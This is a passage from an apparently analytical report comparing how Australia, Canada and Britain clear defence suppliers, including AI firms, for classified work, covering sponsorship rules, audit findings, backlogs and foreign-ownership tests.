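Suppose a 30-person software company in Adelaide makes a program that predicts when vehicles will need repairs. It has no Defence contract but wants one, so it follows the department's advice and applies for Entry level in all four domains. The operations director becomes Chief Security Officer, the IT manager becomes Security Officer, and both apply for Baseline clearances. The company writes its security policies, sets up its DISP@ address on an Australian server and starts work on the Essential Eight.

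The cyber work could take months. The Australian Department of Defence's *Industry Engagement Update September 2026* (2026) describes one member that needed six months, in regular contact with assessors, to close its gaps and reach Maturity Level 2. Under the conditional pathway, the Adelaide company might become a member before finishing that work.

A year later, Defence invites tenders for a version of the program trained on SECRET maintenance records. If the company's developers can do all the work inside a Defence building on a Defence network, the company may not need to upgrade, and Defence can sponsor their clearances. This route is cheaper, but the developers would be limited to the tools and computing power the department provided. An AI lab that chose it would also have to put its model on the department's machines.

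If the tender requires the company to hold the records itself, the company needs Level 2 for its premises, networks and staff, and therefore for governance too. It submits an upgrade form (AE250) with a justification and a new foreign-ownership form. The contract manager supports the company's case by notifying the industry security branch of the contract. Officials then reassess the company's suitability.

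The company now needs a room accredited to hold SECRET material and a network accredited to process it, with the servers in a suitably secure zone. Different parts of the department handle the membership and the network accreditation. Both security officers need higher clearances, and the IT manager cannot sponsor any of the developers until his own NV1 is granted. If the company does not apply for his clearance until it has won the contract, the whole project team could have to wait for it.

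Once the company meets the Level 2 requirements, the department issues a revised certificate and informs the contract manager. The company might already have signed the contract by then. According to Brennan and Dorman, Defence can in some circumstances contract with a supplier that has committed to obtaining membership within a set period. In Britain, the company would need its clearance before signing. The Australian approach lets a small supplier secure a contract before it pays for an accredited room and network, but the supplier could be in breach of that contract if the accreditation fails.

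## Canada: the Contract Security Program and the Controlled Goods Program

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that buys goods and services for much of the federal government, runs both the Contract Security Program (CSP) and the Controlled Goods Program (CGP). Only the CSP depends on government contracts, so an AI company could fall under one program, both or neither.

The CSP's authority comes from the department's general power to serve the rest of government, from security policy set by the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee that makes rules for departments) and from the clauses in each contract. A firm that breaks the program's rules mainly risks losing its clearance and its contracts, although secrecy law also protects classified information. The CGP's authority comes from Part 2 of the *Defence Production Act* (1985), and a firm that knowingly handles controlled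 goods without registration or an exemption commits a crime.

### Two levels of contract clearance

At the start of a purchase, officials fill in a security requirements check list, which sets out the level of approval the supplier needs. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual* (2020) gives these main differences between the two levels:

| | Designated organization screening | Facility security clearance |
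|---|---|---|
| Material | Protected A and B | Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with NATO and foreign equivalents |
| Minimum screening | Company security officer; in some cases owners and partners | Company security officer and the key senior officials whom the program names |
| Longest validity | 2 years | 1 year |

For the lower level, the security officer needs "reliability status", which requires a check of the officer's honesty over the past five years. The checks for Secret and Top Secret clearances also cover loyalty to Canada and go back ten years. Protected C material requires enhanced screening. A bidder that must see sensitive material to prepare its bid can get a provisional clearance for the bidding stage only.

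To renew either approval, a firm must have a current contract with security requirements, be taking part in an international program that has them, or have bid for suitable work within the past year. Otherwise, Public Services and Procurement Canada ends the approval. An AI lab therefore could not keep a Canadian approval in reserve for future work, though it might be able to do so with DISP membership in Australia. The department changed who is eligible for screening in May 2022 (*Phase 2 of changes to the security screening process*).

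### Security officers, senior officials and parent companies

The company security officer and any alternates must be employees, work in Canada and, as a rule, be Canadian citizens. On security matters, the officer reports to senior officials of the firm who hold Canadian clearances, so a lab's Toronto security officer could not simply report to an uncleared security chief in San Francisco.

The department can require screening for any director, executive or other person with control or influence over the firm. Some senior officials instead sign an attestation that excludes them from sensitive material. If one of them later sees such material, the department may suspend the firm's clearance.

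Each subsidiary is a separate legal entity and needs its own approval and security officer, even if the group also appoints a corporate officer to oversee them. Before a subsidiary can keep classified material on its premises, its parent must either hold a facility clearance at the same level or agree to be excluded from that material. Exclusion could be awkward for an AI lab whose head-office engineers administer all the company's computers remotely. The Toronto subsidiary would probably need a system that its parent could not access. The department also assesses foreign ownership and can refuse a firm if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

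### Storing documents and using computers

The department grants a document safeguarding capability, the approval to keep sensitive material on site, only after the contract award and an inspection. Each approval covers one site and one contract, so a room approved for one Secret contract may need a new approval for the next.

The IT inspection of the firm's own computers comes next. The inspector has to find that the remaining risk is low, and the firm breaches its contract if it uses the system before the approval letter arrives. The approval lasts only as long as the contracts named in the letter, so an AI lab with a computing cluster approved for one department's data might need another inspection before the cluster could take a second department's data.

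Sending protected or classified information abroad requires permission from Canada's designated security authority, the office that handles industrial security with allied governments. Under the manual, a lab would have to request this permission before processing a Canadian department's protected or classified files in an American data centre. Australia's data rule, read literally, would prohibit overseas processing.

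The department charges no fee for screening, but firms pay their own security costs. Holding a clearance is less secret in Canada than in Britain. The manual states that it "is not a secret in and of itself", but a firm may not advertise its status or level.

### Subcontractors and staff abroad

The CSP clears only organisations and staff located in Canada. A firm must be able to prove it has a permanent physical location and a principal place of business there, or it may lose its clearance. If a Canadian contractor wants to give classified work to a foreign subcontractor, both the CSP and the contracting authority must agree in writing. The CSP asks the subcontractor's government to verify that the subcontractor is cleared, or to clear it under an agreement between the two countries. An engineer at a lab's California headquarters who joined a secret Toronto project would presumably need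 an American clearance.

Within Canada, the CSP must approve every subcontract that has security requirements, at each level of the supply chain. Very small suppliers have a simpler route, in which the main contractor can obtain and hold screenings for a few of their staff, provided that those staff live in Canada and work only at a government site or at the main contractor's approved premises. This could suit a two-person AI consultancy better than a full clearance.

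### Suspension and revocation

CSP inspectors may visit a cleared firm at any time, with or without notice. If they confirm a violation, the department suspends the clearance and gives the firm 30 days to explain how it will correct the problem. During the suspension, the departments that placed the contracts decide whether existing work may continue. If the firm's answer is inadequate, the department revokes the clearance, recommends that other departments end their contracts with the firm, and terminates the clearances of all the firm's employees.

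Grounds for suspension range from serious security failures to out-of-date contact details. They include refusing to tell the CSP about contracts from foreign governments that involve classified information, which could matter to a lab that works for several governments.

### The federal evaluation

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Contract Security Program* covers April 2011 to March 2017. It traces the program to 1941, when the wartime Department of Munitions and Supply set up a branch to protect factories from espionage and sabotage. By March 2017 the program had 252 full-time staff and more than 20,000 registered organisations, up from about 12,000 five years earlier. Nearly 700,000 people held a security status or clearance.

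The evaluators counted five known security breaches over the six years, all of which the program considered low risk. Their example was packaging that was damaged in transit, leaving its contents visible. But the count appears in their discussion of foreign governments' information, so it may not include every breach of Canadian material. It also depends on firms noticing and reporting breaches. Reporting was among the duties that company security officers knew least well in the evaluators' survey, though only 22% of the officers who received the survey gave usable answers. The low breach count is therefore weak evidence that the program would stop a foreign intelligence service, which would try to leave no trace.

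The program also carried out 453 investigations into possible rule-breaking. Most found administrative faults, such as a firm advertising its clearance on its website. Only one led to revocation, after a contractor had given work to an unregistered subcontractor.

Delays were a larger complaint. The average time for a Secret facility clearance fell from 258 days in 2011–12 to 139 days in 2016–17, but approval to store Secret documents still took 233 days. Storage approval comes second, so a firm that needed both could have waited about a year. As requests to screen individuals increased, the share of classified screenings completed within 75 days fell from 82% to 54% over the same period. Some officials thought the delays could unfairly favour contractors whose staff already had clearances.

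The department replied that it had met its published screening times in the four quarters before its response. The program mostly measured its own speed, and the evaluators also warned that this could push staff to work less carefully.

They also found that the CGP might suspend a firm over its ownership while the CSP still cleared it, because the CSP usually examined companies less thoroughly. The department promised to review how it assessed ownership and to rewrite its security manual. The new manual took effect in August 2020.

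### Controlled goods: a duty without a contract

*Bill S-25* added the controlled goods rules to the Defence Production Act. The Controlled Goods Program began in 2001 to strengthen a defence trade agreement with the United States. It supports Canada's special exemption from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on arms exports. Canada therefore has a strong trade interest in keeping the program credible to the US government.

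Under the Act, nobody may knowingly examine, possess or transfer a controlled good unless they are registered or exempt. "Transfer" includes disclosing the good's content "in any manner", so a firm could break the law by showing a controlled design on a screen to an unauthorized person.

To register, a business must be incorporated in Canada or have legal authority to operate there. The Government of Canada's *Controlled Goods Regulations* (2001) require it to describe the goods, say where it will keep them and name every owner of 20% or more. Officials assess the person who signs the application and any of these owners who are individuals. Registration lasts up to five years, and the firm cannot transfer it to another company. The firm must normally report a new owner of 20% or more at least 32 business days before the purchase or within one business day of learning about it, whichever is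 later. An AI start-up taking on a new lead investor might have to allow for this notice period in its funding timetable.

Every registered company must have a designated official who is a Canadian citizen or permanent resident living in Canada. The government assesses and certifies this person, who then assesses the firm's other employees at least every five years. The official reviews each employee's criminal record, finances, jobs, travel, homes and close associations to judge whether the employee might pass controlled goods to someone without authority to have them.

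The designated official decides how much access each employee gets, and the firm must follow that decision. If an employee seems high-risk, the official must ask the government to do its own assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guideline on Controlled Goods Program registration* recommends one designated official for every 150 employees with access. Under the CSP, by contrast, the government screens employees itself. Screening by the company is probably quicker, but it relies on an employee being willing to refuse colleagues access.

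### Foreign workers

The Controlled Goods Program treats any employee or director as a "temporary worker" unless they are a citizen or permanent resident who ordinarily lives in Canada. Temporary workers, international students and visitors need a certificate of exemption before they can access controlled goods. The government, rather than the firm, assesses temporary workers, who must supply a certificate of good conduct from each country where they have spent six or more consecutive months in the past five years. These requirements could delay many researchers at an AI firm that recruits worldwide.

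Employees of companies registered under ITAR become exempt as soon as they give the Canadian firm proof of their job, their employer's registration and their own eligibility, meaning that the United States has not barred or suspended them. An American lab registered under ITAR could therefore send engineers to Toronto to work on controlled software without applying to the CGP for each one.

### Inspections and penalties

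Registered firms must write a security plan for each site, train their staff and report any actual or potential breach within three days of discovering it. They must also record every controlled good they receive, transfer or dispose of, and keep those records until five years after their registration ends. Inspectors may enter any place at a reasonable time, question people, demand documents and remove controlled goods. They may also order whoever is in charge to take specific measures.

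Unauthorised possession, examination or transfer can bring a fine of up to $2 million, ten years in prison or both. For less serious cases, the maximum is a $100,000 fine and two years in prison. A court can treat each day of a continuing offence as a separate offence, and it can convict directors who took part in a company's offence or acquiesced in it. Breaches of other duties, such as record-keeping, carry a maximum of a $25,000 fine and 12 months in prison, although a firm can often defend itself by proving it took all due care.

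### Whether the list covers AI

The Government of Canada's Controlled Goods List, a schedule to the Act, does not mention artificial intelligence or model weights in its own text. But it incorporates large parts of the guide to Canada's export controls, and anything of American origin that ITAR defines as a "defense article". It also includes several kinds of software and technology that an AI company might produce:

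- software specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using other controlled goods;
- software specially designed or modified so that uncontrolled equipment can perform the military functions of controlled equipment;
- technology required to develop, produce or use controlled goods;
- flight control systems that let military drones swarm, including to coordinate targeting; and
- automated command and control systems for military use.

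These items would probably not cover a general-purpose model, because its developer did not specially design it for a military function, but they would probably cover a version trained to coordinate armed drones. Weights could count as either "software" or "technology". The list covers both, so the distinction may matter less than what the developer built the model to do.

An engineer who pasted controlled technical data, such as a missile design, into a chatbot run by an unregistered company would probably be transferring a controlled good. If a lab trained a model on such data, the model might later reveal it to an unregistered user. Prosecutors would have to show that the lab knew it was transferring a controlled good, which could be difficult if nobody knew what the model had memorised.

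The Government of Canada's *Identifying controlled goods* makes applicants responsible for finding their item on the list and deciding whether ITAR applies before they are eligible to register. A lab could not register an ordinary commercial model just to show customers that it takes security seriously.

Industrial security programs usually don't cover a firm's own property, but the CGP applies to any listed item, no matter who owns it or paid for it. The federal cabinet can amend the list by regulation, on the joint recommendation of the responsible minister and the foreign minister, so it might be able to add some model weights without a new Act. Labs in Canada would then have to register and control access to those weights even if they had no government customers.

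However, registration would give a lab's weights only limited protection, because firms write their own security plans and the regulations set no technical standard for computers. The program is better suited to controlling who has access than to keeping out a state's hackers.

### Changes to defence procurement

Canada launched a Defence Investment Agency in 2025 to handle large military purchases. On 6 October 2026, the government introduced Bill C-40 to turn the agency into a Crown corporation, a state-owned company that operates at arm's length from ministers (Duggan, 2026, *Liberals table bill to make Defence Investment Agency a Crown corporation*). A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in late November. At that time, the government was considering whether the agency should also handle smaller contracts (Lord, 2026, *Ottawa considering lower contract threshold for defence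 procurement agency*).

The bill would also revise and rename the Defence Production Act. In *Defence Investment Incorporated*, Lagassé (2026) expects the corporation to work outside the government's standard contracting processes, including those of the Treasury Board. Since the CSP draws part of its authority from Treasury Board policy, officials may have to clarify how the program applies to the corporation's contracts.

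According to the law firm BLG (2026), an earlier version of the reform, Bill C-31, would have left controlled goods with the Minister of Public Works while another minister took over defence purchasing. If Parliament keeps that division, an AI company could negotiate a contract with the new corporation but still answer to the existing department on controlled goods. Defence suppliers will also face a separate cyber certification scheme, which Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Security requirements for contracting with the Government of Canada* lists alongside the CSP.

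### One AI firm and two programs

A Toronto company with 40 employees that trains a model to spot damaged pipelines in drone footage and sells it to energy companies would not have to join either program, however valuable the model's weights are.

A federal department then hires the company to analyse footage marked Protected B. The company needs designated organization screening from the CSP, and the employees on the project need reliability status. If they work on the department's computers, this screening may be enough. To analyse the footage on its own servers, the company must also get approval for its office and its IT system. The CGP does not apply, because footage of pipelines is not a controlled good.

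Later, a Canadian drone manufacturer asks for a version that lets its commercial drones recognise armoured vehicles and share targets with one another. No government department is involved, but the new software would probably be a controlled good, so the company building it should register with the CGP before starting work. It nominates its head of engineering as designated official. One of her best engineers, a Brazilian on a work permit, has to stay on the pipeline model until the government issues his exemption.

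The Department of National Defence then offers the company a contract to improve the software with Secret flight recordings. The company now needs both programs, because its CGP registration does not replace a facility security clearance. The Brazilian engineer's exemption does not let him see the recordings. If the improved weights could reveal secret information from the recordings, they might be both classified and controlled, and the company would have to protect them under both sets of rules. The pipeline model they came from would still be an ordinary commercial product.

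## Government sponsorship and voluntary membership as ways in

A British firm cannot apply for a Facility Security Clearance itself, while an Australian firm can apply for DISP membership before it has any government business. Canada has long used sponsors, and since 2022 it has tied clearance to a live bid or contract. These rules affect how easily a newcomer can get into classified work and how many firms officials have to check.

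### Who may start the process

Under the Ministry of Defence's policy, a British firm's sponsor is usually the department or agency that will place the contract. A supplier that already has an FSC can sponsor a company it wants to subcontract classified work to, if the government customer agrees. An allied government that has a security agreement with the UK can also sponsor a British firm, as can an international organisation such as NATO. A start-up with no government contacts might therefore find a sponsor in a large defence contractor.

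Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), the British approval for firms that manage vetted staff, is a little easier to get. Under the UK Government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), a firm can apply even if it has no contract to hold classified material, but it must need to supply vetted workers for government contracts or certain international defence contracts.

Any Australian business can apply, but the Australian Department of Defence tells firms without a Defence contract to apply for Entry level in every domain, and Entry level does not cover classified material. A firm that wants a higher level must justify it, and the justifications the department suggests all involve a current or expected contract or subcontract. For example, a contract manager can notify officials of the work or write a letter of endorsement, or a company sponsoring a subcontractor can write a letter. The rules are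 stricter for cyber security, where a first-time applicant cannot go above Entry level unless it already has an accredited system or a current contract explicitly requires one. An Australian firm that wants to hold SECRET files therefore needs something close to the sponsor used in the British system.

In Canada, an organisation must first get a sponsor, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *About organization security screening*. Since May 2022, the department has screened organisations that have bid for a government contract with security requirements, or are about to receive such a contract or subcontract. It also screens participants in multinational programs, some landlords of federal offices, and organisations it classes as underrepresented. The contracting department confirms that a bid exists, and Public Services and Procurement Canada lets losing bidders complete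 the process. A Canadian firm can therefore get a clearance even if its bid fails, whereas a British firm normally has to win the contract.

### The reforms of 2019 and 2022

Before April 2019, an Australian firm needed a Defence contract to join DISP, and Defence Connect reported that firms held a separate membership for each contract. The Minister for Defence Industry explained the government's decision to open the program in *Major reform to Defence Industry Security Program* (2019). She wanted firms to become "Defence-ready" by setting up their security before they bid for classified work. She also expected membership to make them more competitive, both at home and with Australia's international partners, and to help them protect their intellectual property.

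Canada did the opposite three years later. Officials had reviewed five years of screening and found that close to 90% of the organisations screened had no link to a contract or subcontract with security requirements. They argued that this unnecessary work delayed the firms that did need clearance and weakened security. They also said that more than 30 like-minded countries begin screening only after someone has shown a need for it. Public Services and Procurement Canada described this as the universal practice. Australia is an exception, but its Entry-level membership gives no access to classified material, so Canadian officials may not have counted it as a clearance.

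The Australian and Canadian governments promised similar benefits from opposite reforms. Public Services and Procurement Canada said in *Phase 2 implementation of changes to the Contract Security Program* (2022) that its changes would remove barriers for bidders, diversify supply chains and make Canadian industry more competitive. Both governments could be right, since Australia lets newcomers get approval early, while Canada lets them wait. Canadian procurement officers must give bidders until contract award to obtain clearance, unless bidders need sensitive material to prepare their bids.

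Fasken's *Further Changes to the Contract Security Program’s Organization Security Screening Process* (2022) refers to an earlier bulletin in which the law firm warned that the Canadian changes might cause problems for industry and the government.

### Arguments for each approach

One argument for sponsorship is the need-to-know principle, under which people and firms get access to secrets only if their work requires it. Another is that vetting staff are scarce, and time spent on firms with no classified work leaves less for firms that have some. Sponsorship also limits the number of firms that could hold secrets, but this is a weaker argument because a cleared firm without a contract would normally have none to lose. Without sponsorship, the more plausible danger is that officials busy renewing thousands of idle clearances would inspect firms doing classified work less often.

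Supporters of open membership worry that a firm cannot win a contract without a clearance or get a clearance without a contract. British and Canadian rules formally avoid this problem by letting uncleared firms bid. But the winner's site must be cleared before the contract is signed, so British officials in a hurry have a practical reason to prefer an established supplier.

Open membership may also improve a firm's security before it holds any government secrets. This could matter a good deal, because a foreign intelligence service can steal a promising company's designs long before the company wins a contract. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP*, a senior defence official gave a similar reason for keeping even struggling firms in DISP, citing "the bubble of protection it provides around industry".

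### Australia's backlog

Australia's Defence Industry Security Program had 571 active member companies in October 2018. The Department of Defence thought the reform could bring in up to 3,000 more, mostly at Entry level, but it did not hire enough people to check them. The Australian National Audit Office's *Defence's Contract Administration* (2021) found that the program had six public servants and 12 contractors in 2019–20. Officials kept the new membership records in an Excel spreadsheet.

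By June 2021 the department had received 1,267 applications and granted 657. Another 591 firms were waiting, including 153 with contracts that supported current military operations. The department had planned for much simpler cases than most of those it approved. Only 142 of the 657 successful firms had applied at Entry level for governance.

Firms admitted by January 2021 had waited an average of 6.6 months, though one waited two days and another 534. The average rose to about 11 months in the first half of 2021, probably in part because extra staff were clearing the oldest applications. About a fifth of the 657 memberships were granted within the department's advertised times, though those times applied only to firms that already had all the necessary clearances and accreditations.

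The audit office's figures for January 2021 show which applicants were in the queue:

| Applicant's tie to Defence | Applications | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract supporting a current operation | 428 | 165 | 39% |
| Another Defence contract | 266 | 19 | 7% |
| Planning to tender or negotiating | 113 | 14 | 12% |
| No tie and no immediate tender | 285 | 21 | 7% |

The 398 firms in the last two rows had no contract, so the old rules would have kept them out. But the other 694 had contracts, and many of the applicants were existing members whom the department had told to reapply. Opening the program therefore explains only part of the backlog. Firms with no tie to Defence were doing about as well as firms with ordinary contracts. That probably changed after January 2021, when the department began processing applications by priority and put firms with no tie last.

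More money helped for a while. The program had over 80 staff and a budget of $22.6 million in 2021–22. By December 2022 it had 1,268 members, and officials told the Parliament of Australia that they were finalising most Entry and Level 1 applications in under three months. Applications at SECRET and above took six to 12 months. Membership had roughly doubled from 571 companies in 2018. The parliamentary report gives a starting figure of about 165 members, but that probably leaves out firms that had joined under the old rules.

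The backlog later returned. A 2025 version of the Australian Department of Defence's *Before applying* page gave a processing time of around 90 days for priority applications, counted from when an officer took up the case. A firm could join a faster queue for urgent cases only if a senior Defence official endorsed it, which a company with no contacts in the department would struggle to arrange. In 2026 the department said that every application now had an officer, but it was still working through the backlog.

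Voluntary membership lets newcomers apply but gives them little priority with officials. When staff are short, the firms that the 2019 reform was meant to attract wait longest.

### Whether members followed the rules

The audit office also found that the department did not know which of its 16,503 active contracts required DISP membership, so it could not tell whether every firm that needed to be a member was one. The German-owned shipbuilder Luerssen, for example, became a member nearly three and a half years after signing a navy patrol vessel contract that required membership.

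The department found more serious gaps in 2019, when it reviewed 131 unfinished applications in its old database and identified 13 firms working at SECRET or above without membership. Nine of these firms still had active contracts and had been doing the classified work for between 16 months and five and a half years.

The department also did little to supervise actual members. By March 2021 it had completed in-depth reviews of four of its more than 650 members, and only one of the four agreed to fix everything the reviewers had raised. Members reported 294 security incidents in the first 11 months of 2020. The department classed 172 of them as major and investigated one.

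Some of these problems predate open membership. The 13 firms were in records from before the reform, when membership depended on having a contract, and the department told auditors that it had no system for checking members' compliance until August 2019. Tying clearance to contracts is evidently not enough if nobody checks the contracts.

Checks on members increased. By late 2022 the department was reviewing about 500 firms a year in some depth, planning 20 to 30 full audits, and preparing to expel members that persistently broke the rules. Tracking which contracts required membership was harder. When Parliament asked how many contracts had led to action for non-compliance, the Australian Government (2024) answered that DISP is "a membership rather than a contract based program". It had identified about 4,000 contracts from July 2023 to October 2024 that required membership, and about 5,000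 more that might. Contract managers still had to check the second group, and the department had no central register for auditing them.

In principle, British sponsorship makes it easier to link companies to their contracts, because the same body decides what the contract involves, starts the clearance and signs the contract. Australian officials have to match a list of members to a separate and incomplete set of contract records.

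### Canada's expected savings

When it announced the 2022 change, Public Services and Procurement Canada compared its average processing times with the times it hoped to reach for simple requests:

| Approval | Average time | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Designated organization screening | 50 business days | 30 business days in 85% of cases |
| Facility security clearance | 124 business days | 75 business days in 80% of cases |

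These targets would cut waiting times by about 40%. Even if almost nine in ten of the organisations screened had no relevant contract, the new rules remove a smaller share than that because losing bidders still qualify, which helps explain why the cut is not larger. The department said it would revise its official service standards only if processing times improved and stayed better, so the targets are a forecast of what the reform would achieve, not official standards.

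Nor do the Canadian times compare directly with the Australian ones, because they leave out the separate approvals for storage and computers.

Canada's experience before 2022 also complicates the case for sponsorship. Canada required sponsors, yet its register in 2017 was many times the size of Australia's open program. Requiring a sponsor limits numbers only if someone checks that the firm has classified work to do.

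### A firm with valuable technology and no classified contract

A private company might develop an unusually good underwater sensor that foreign navies would like to copy, but sell it only to marine biologists.

In Britain, the company cannot apply on its own to join the industrial security program. It can talk to the Ministry of Defence and bid for work, or persuade a cleared contractor to bring it into a project. The company decides its own security arrangements until one of these routes leads to a need for classified material on its premises or for vetted staff on a government contract.

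In Australia, a frontier AI lab can apply for Entry-level membership immediately. It would have to meet the requirements at its own expense and would probably wait at the back of the queue. Membership would give it training, advice and some official scrutiny, but to move to a higher level it would need a customer or contractor to vouch for the work.

In Canada, a company has to find a tender with security requirements that it can plausibly bid for, and send its screening forms with the bid. If it loses, it can still finish the screening, but it must keep bidding to stay cleared. If its facility clearance lapses, it has a year to revive it by bidding on a new tender, and if the lower level of approval lapses, it has two years.

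None of the three countries would give the company a SECRET-level clearance just because its own designs were worth stealing, and the same would apply to an AI lab with valuable model weights.

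## How each program tests for foreign ownership, control or influence

A firm with a foreign owner can still qualify for classified work in Britain, Australia or Canada. Officials consider whether a foreign interest could use its position to obtain secrets or interfere with the work, and whether anything would reduce that risk. They call the problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The local subsidiary of an American lab will always have some FOCI, because the parent owns the shares and can normally choose the directors.

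### Definitions

The British and Australian definitions of FOCI are nearly the same. Under Ministry of Defence policy, a supplier is under FOCI whenever a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the supplier's management or operations in a way that may be contrary to UK national security. The power can be direct or indirect, and need not be used. The Australian Department of Defence's definition, in Control 16.1, omits the reference to national security, so taken literally it covers every foreign-controlled member of DISP, however harmless the owner.

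*Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI)* (2023), a one-page fact sheet from the Australian Department of Defence, gives a fuller definition that includes harm. It covers power that may lead to unauthorised access to classified information, damage the performance of classified contracts or otherwise harm national security. The power can come from shares, contracts "or other means", and it counts "whether or not exercisable". The last phrase could matter to an AI start-up whose loan from a foreign investor later converts into shares, because officials could take the investor's votes into account before the conversion.

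Canada's current manual has no equivalent sentence. Public Services and Procurement Canada instead describes an evaluation of how much authority, ownership, control or influence foreign interests "may have" over a Canadian organisation. This wording seems broad enough to include power they have not used. But the Canadian evaluation is mainly about outsiders gaining access to sensitive information, whereas the British and Australian definitions also cover interference with the firm's operations.

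### Britain: five factors and a half-British board

The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), which clears British defence suppliers, reviews five factors relating to the supplier, the foreign interest and the foreign interest's government:

- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK;
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer or of enforcement action;
- the type and sensitivity of the assets the site will hold;
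- the nature and extent of the foreign influence; and
- how much of the supplier a foreign government or other party owns or controls.

American officials use a very similar list, set out in federal regulations (eCFR). They also consider the firm's record of obeying US law, any security agreements with the foreign country, and every parent company in the ownership chain.

The Ministry of Defence publishes no weighting or pass mark for its five factors, so ISAC has wide discretion. Because one factor is the sensitivity of the assets, the same owner might be acceptable for a site holding a few SECRET drawings but not for one holding material that would do more damage if disclosed.

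The rules on directors are firmer. At least half of the board must be British nationals who legally reside in the UK. British dual nationals count, subject to any restrictions. If only half of the directors are British, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may insist on a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold particularly large quantities of classified material.

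A supplier can meet the half-British board rule with a UK management board, so an American parent's board could remain entirely American. The policy presents the rule as a further safeguard for foreign-owned suppliers, but elsewhere applies it to every supplier. A foreign-owned firm's directors therefore face closer scrutiny, but the minimum share who must be British is no higher.

A casting vote stops foreign directors from outvoting British ones, but someone who owns all of a British company's shares can normally replace its directors. The supplier would have to report the change immediately, and ISAC would repeat its checks. But ISAC might learn of the replacement only afterwards, because the policy requires advance notice only "where possible".

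The same reporting duty covers several other events:

- a proposed change of ownership or control, including a purchase that takes any foreign interest to 5% or more of the company's stock;
- the appointment of a foreign or dual national who could influence which staff work on classified projects or need access to classified assets; and
- a share purchase that would let someone who is not British make or influence such appointments.

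Reaching the 5% figure means a company must file a report, but does not by itself lead to refusal. The rule on appointments could affect a lab more often, since an American head of recruitment in its London office might well have influence over appointments.

A buyer can inherit a supplier's government contracts only if the contracting authority and ISAC are satisfied that the new owner will protect classified assets and that the supplier still meets the criteria for clearance. ISAC also requires security clauses in every contract that gives a supplier classified assets to safeguard, and the supplier must put similar clauses in its classified subcontracts. Beyond these clauses and the board rule, the policy names no standard remedies for foreign influence, so an applicant concerned about it would have to work out a remedy with its adviser.

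### Australia: a questionnaire about money and management

Australian applicants complete a long declaration. The table lists the main questions from the Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence* (2023), the paper form that members now use only when upgrading.

| Subject | What the firm must declare |
|---|---|
| Single foreign holder | A holding of 20% or more, alone or with associates |
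| Several foreign holders | A combined holding of 40% or more |
| Control | Any other foreign interest that amounts to control or influence |
| Leadership | Foreign directors and senior managers; foreign power over appointments; leaders' jobs with foreign companies |
| Contracts | Foreign agreements made in the last financial year and worth 20% or more of revenue |
| Non-monetary arrangements | Any with a foreign party |
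| Debts and obligations | More than 20% of net worth owed to foreign parties |
| Revenue | 20% or more from a single foreign source |

The firm also provides an ownership chart that includes parent companies, joint ventures and ultimate beneficiaries. It can describe any other factors in response to a final question.

New applicants answer similar questions online. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *How to Complete a DISP Membership Application* (2025), they must add together all foreign holdings when applying the 20% threshold. Four unrelated foreign investors with 5% each would therefore trigger it, but would trigger neither the 20% nor the 40% question on the paper form. The online version also adds together contracts with different companies from the same foreign country.

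Both versions count dual citizens as foreign persons, so an Australian director who also holds a British passport should be listed on the form. The definition of "associate" includes relatives and business partners. It also links a foreign government to its other state entities and investors, so a government could not avoid the 20% threshold by dividing a holding between its pension fund and a state bank.

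An applicant can answer "yes" and still pass, and the Australian Department of Defence publishes no scoring rules. It gives each member a FOCI rating, which contract managers can consult when judging the risk of a purchase. Brennan and Dorman describe a stricter system, in which a company that does not meet the FOCI tests is ineligible whatever its technical abilities. The two accounts are compatible if officials refuse the worst cases and rate the rest, which Control 16.1 allows. The department can refuse an applicant on national-interest grounds, or restrict it to a certain level in one or more domains. It also considers dealings with sanctioned regimes and listed terrorist organisations when it assesses eligibility.

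Unlike Britain, Australia has no general quota for local directors. The closest equivalent is a rule in the factsheet that a body of Australian citizens must agree to a member's annual security report. Officials can ask for more information, require a remediation program or limit the membership, but Control 16.1 does not list ways to reduce foreign influence, such as commitments a foreign parent could make to get a better rating.

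Annex A requires members to report changes in ownership, board membership, and financial structure or control. Unlike the British rule, it sets no minimum percentage, so a member can't cite a published threshold as a reason for not reporting a small foreign investment. Members must file a new declaration for both actual and potential changes in their FOCI status.

After a sale, Defence updates its assessment. Brennan and Dorman add that the buyer will very probably need Defence's written consent under the target's existing contracts, which often let Defence terminate if the buyer doesn't get it. These steps are separate from the government's review of foreign acquisitions.

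### Canada: a country rule, then case-by-case judgment

One Canadian rule appears to leave officials no discretion. Under the manual, a firm is ineligible for either level of organisation clearance if any of its foreign owners are from a state that is outside NATO "or does not have" a security agreement with Canada. The rule covers direct, intermediate and ultimate ownership, and the manual gives no minimum percentage.

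Read strictly, the wording requires a country to pass both tests, which would exclude owners from Australia because it is not in NATO. Officials presumably mean to exclude only countries that fail both. The lack of a percentage threshold is harder to explain, because a large listed company will often have at least a few shareholders from countries that fail both.

If the firm passes the country rule, officials can evaluate its foreign influence in more detail, but the current section 3.3 does not specify exactly when they must. An apparently earlier version, in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 3* on organization screening, required an evaluation for contracts involving classified NATO, foreign or communications-security material, or whenever the program directed one. Each result applied to one contract and remained valid until the foreign influence changed. The current manual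 still links the evaluation to the contract in one provision, which lets the department suspend or revoke a clearance if a firm will not provide full ownership information "where the security requirements of the contract necessitate such information".

The current manual has no list of what officials examine. The archived Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 3* on facility clearances, which covers contracts from before August 2020, had one:

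- the corporate structure up to the ultimate owner;
- foreign directors and officers;
- actual or potential foreign control over who becomes or remains a director or officer;
- ownership of foreign interests;
- foreign contracts and understandings;
- foreign debts and sources of income; and
- directors' relationships with foreign interests.

*It Was Just A Simple Corporate Restructure* (2023), by the law firm Fasken, describes a review of the applicant's corporate structure, including the role and location of its key decision-makers. It warns that foreign influence can raise concerns even when it comes from a close ally such as the United States, and that the remedies may vary considerably between contractors.

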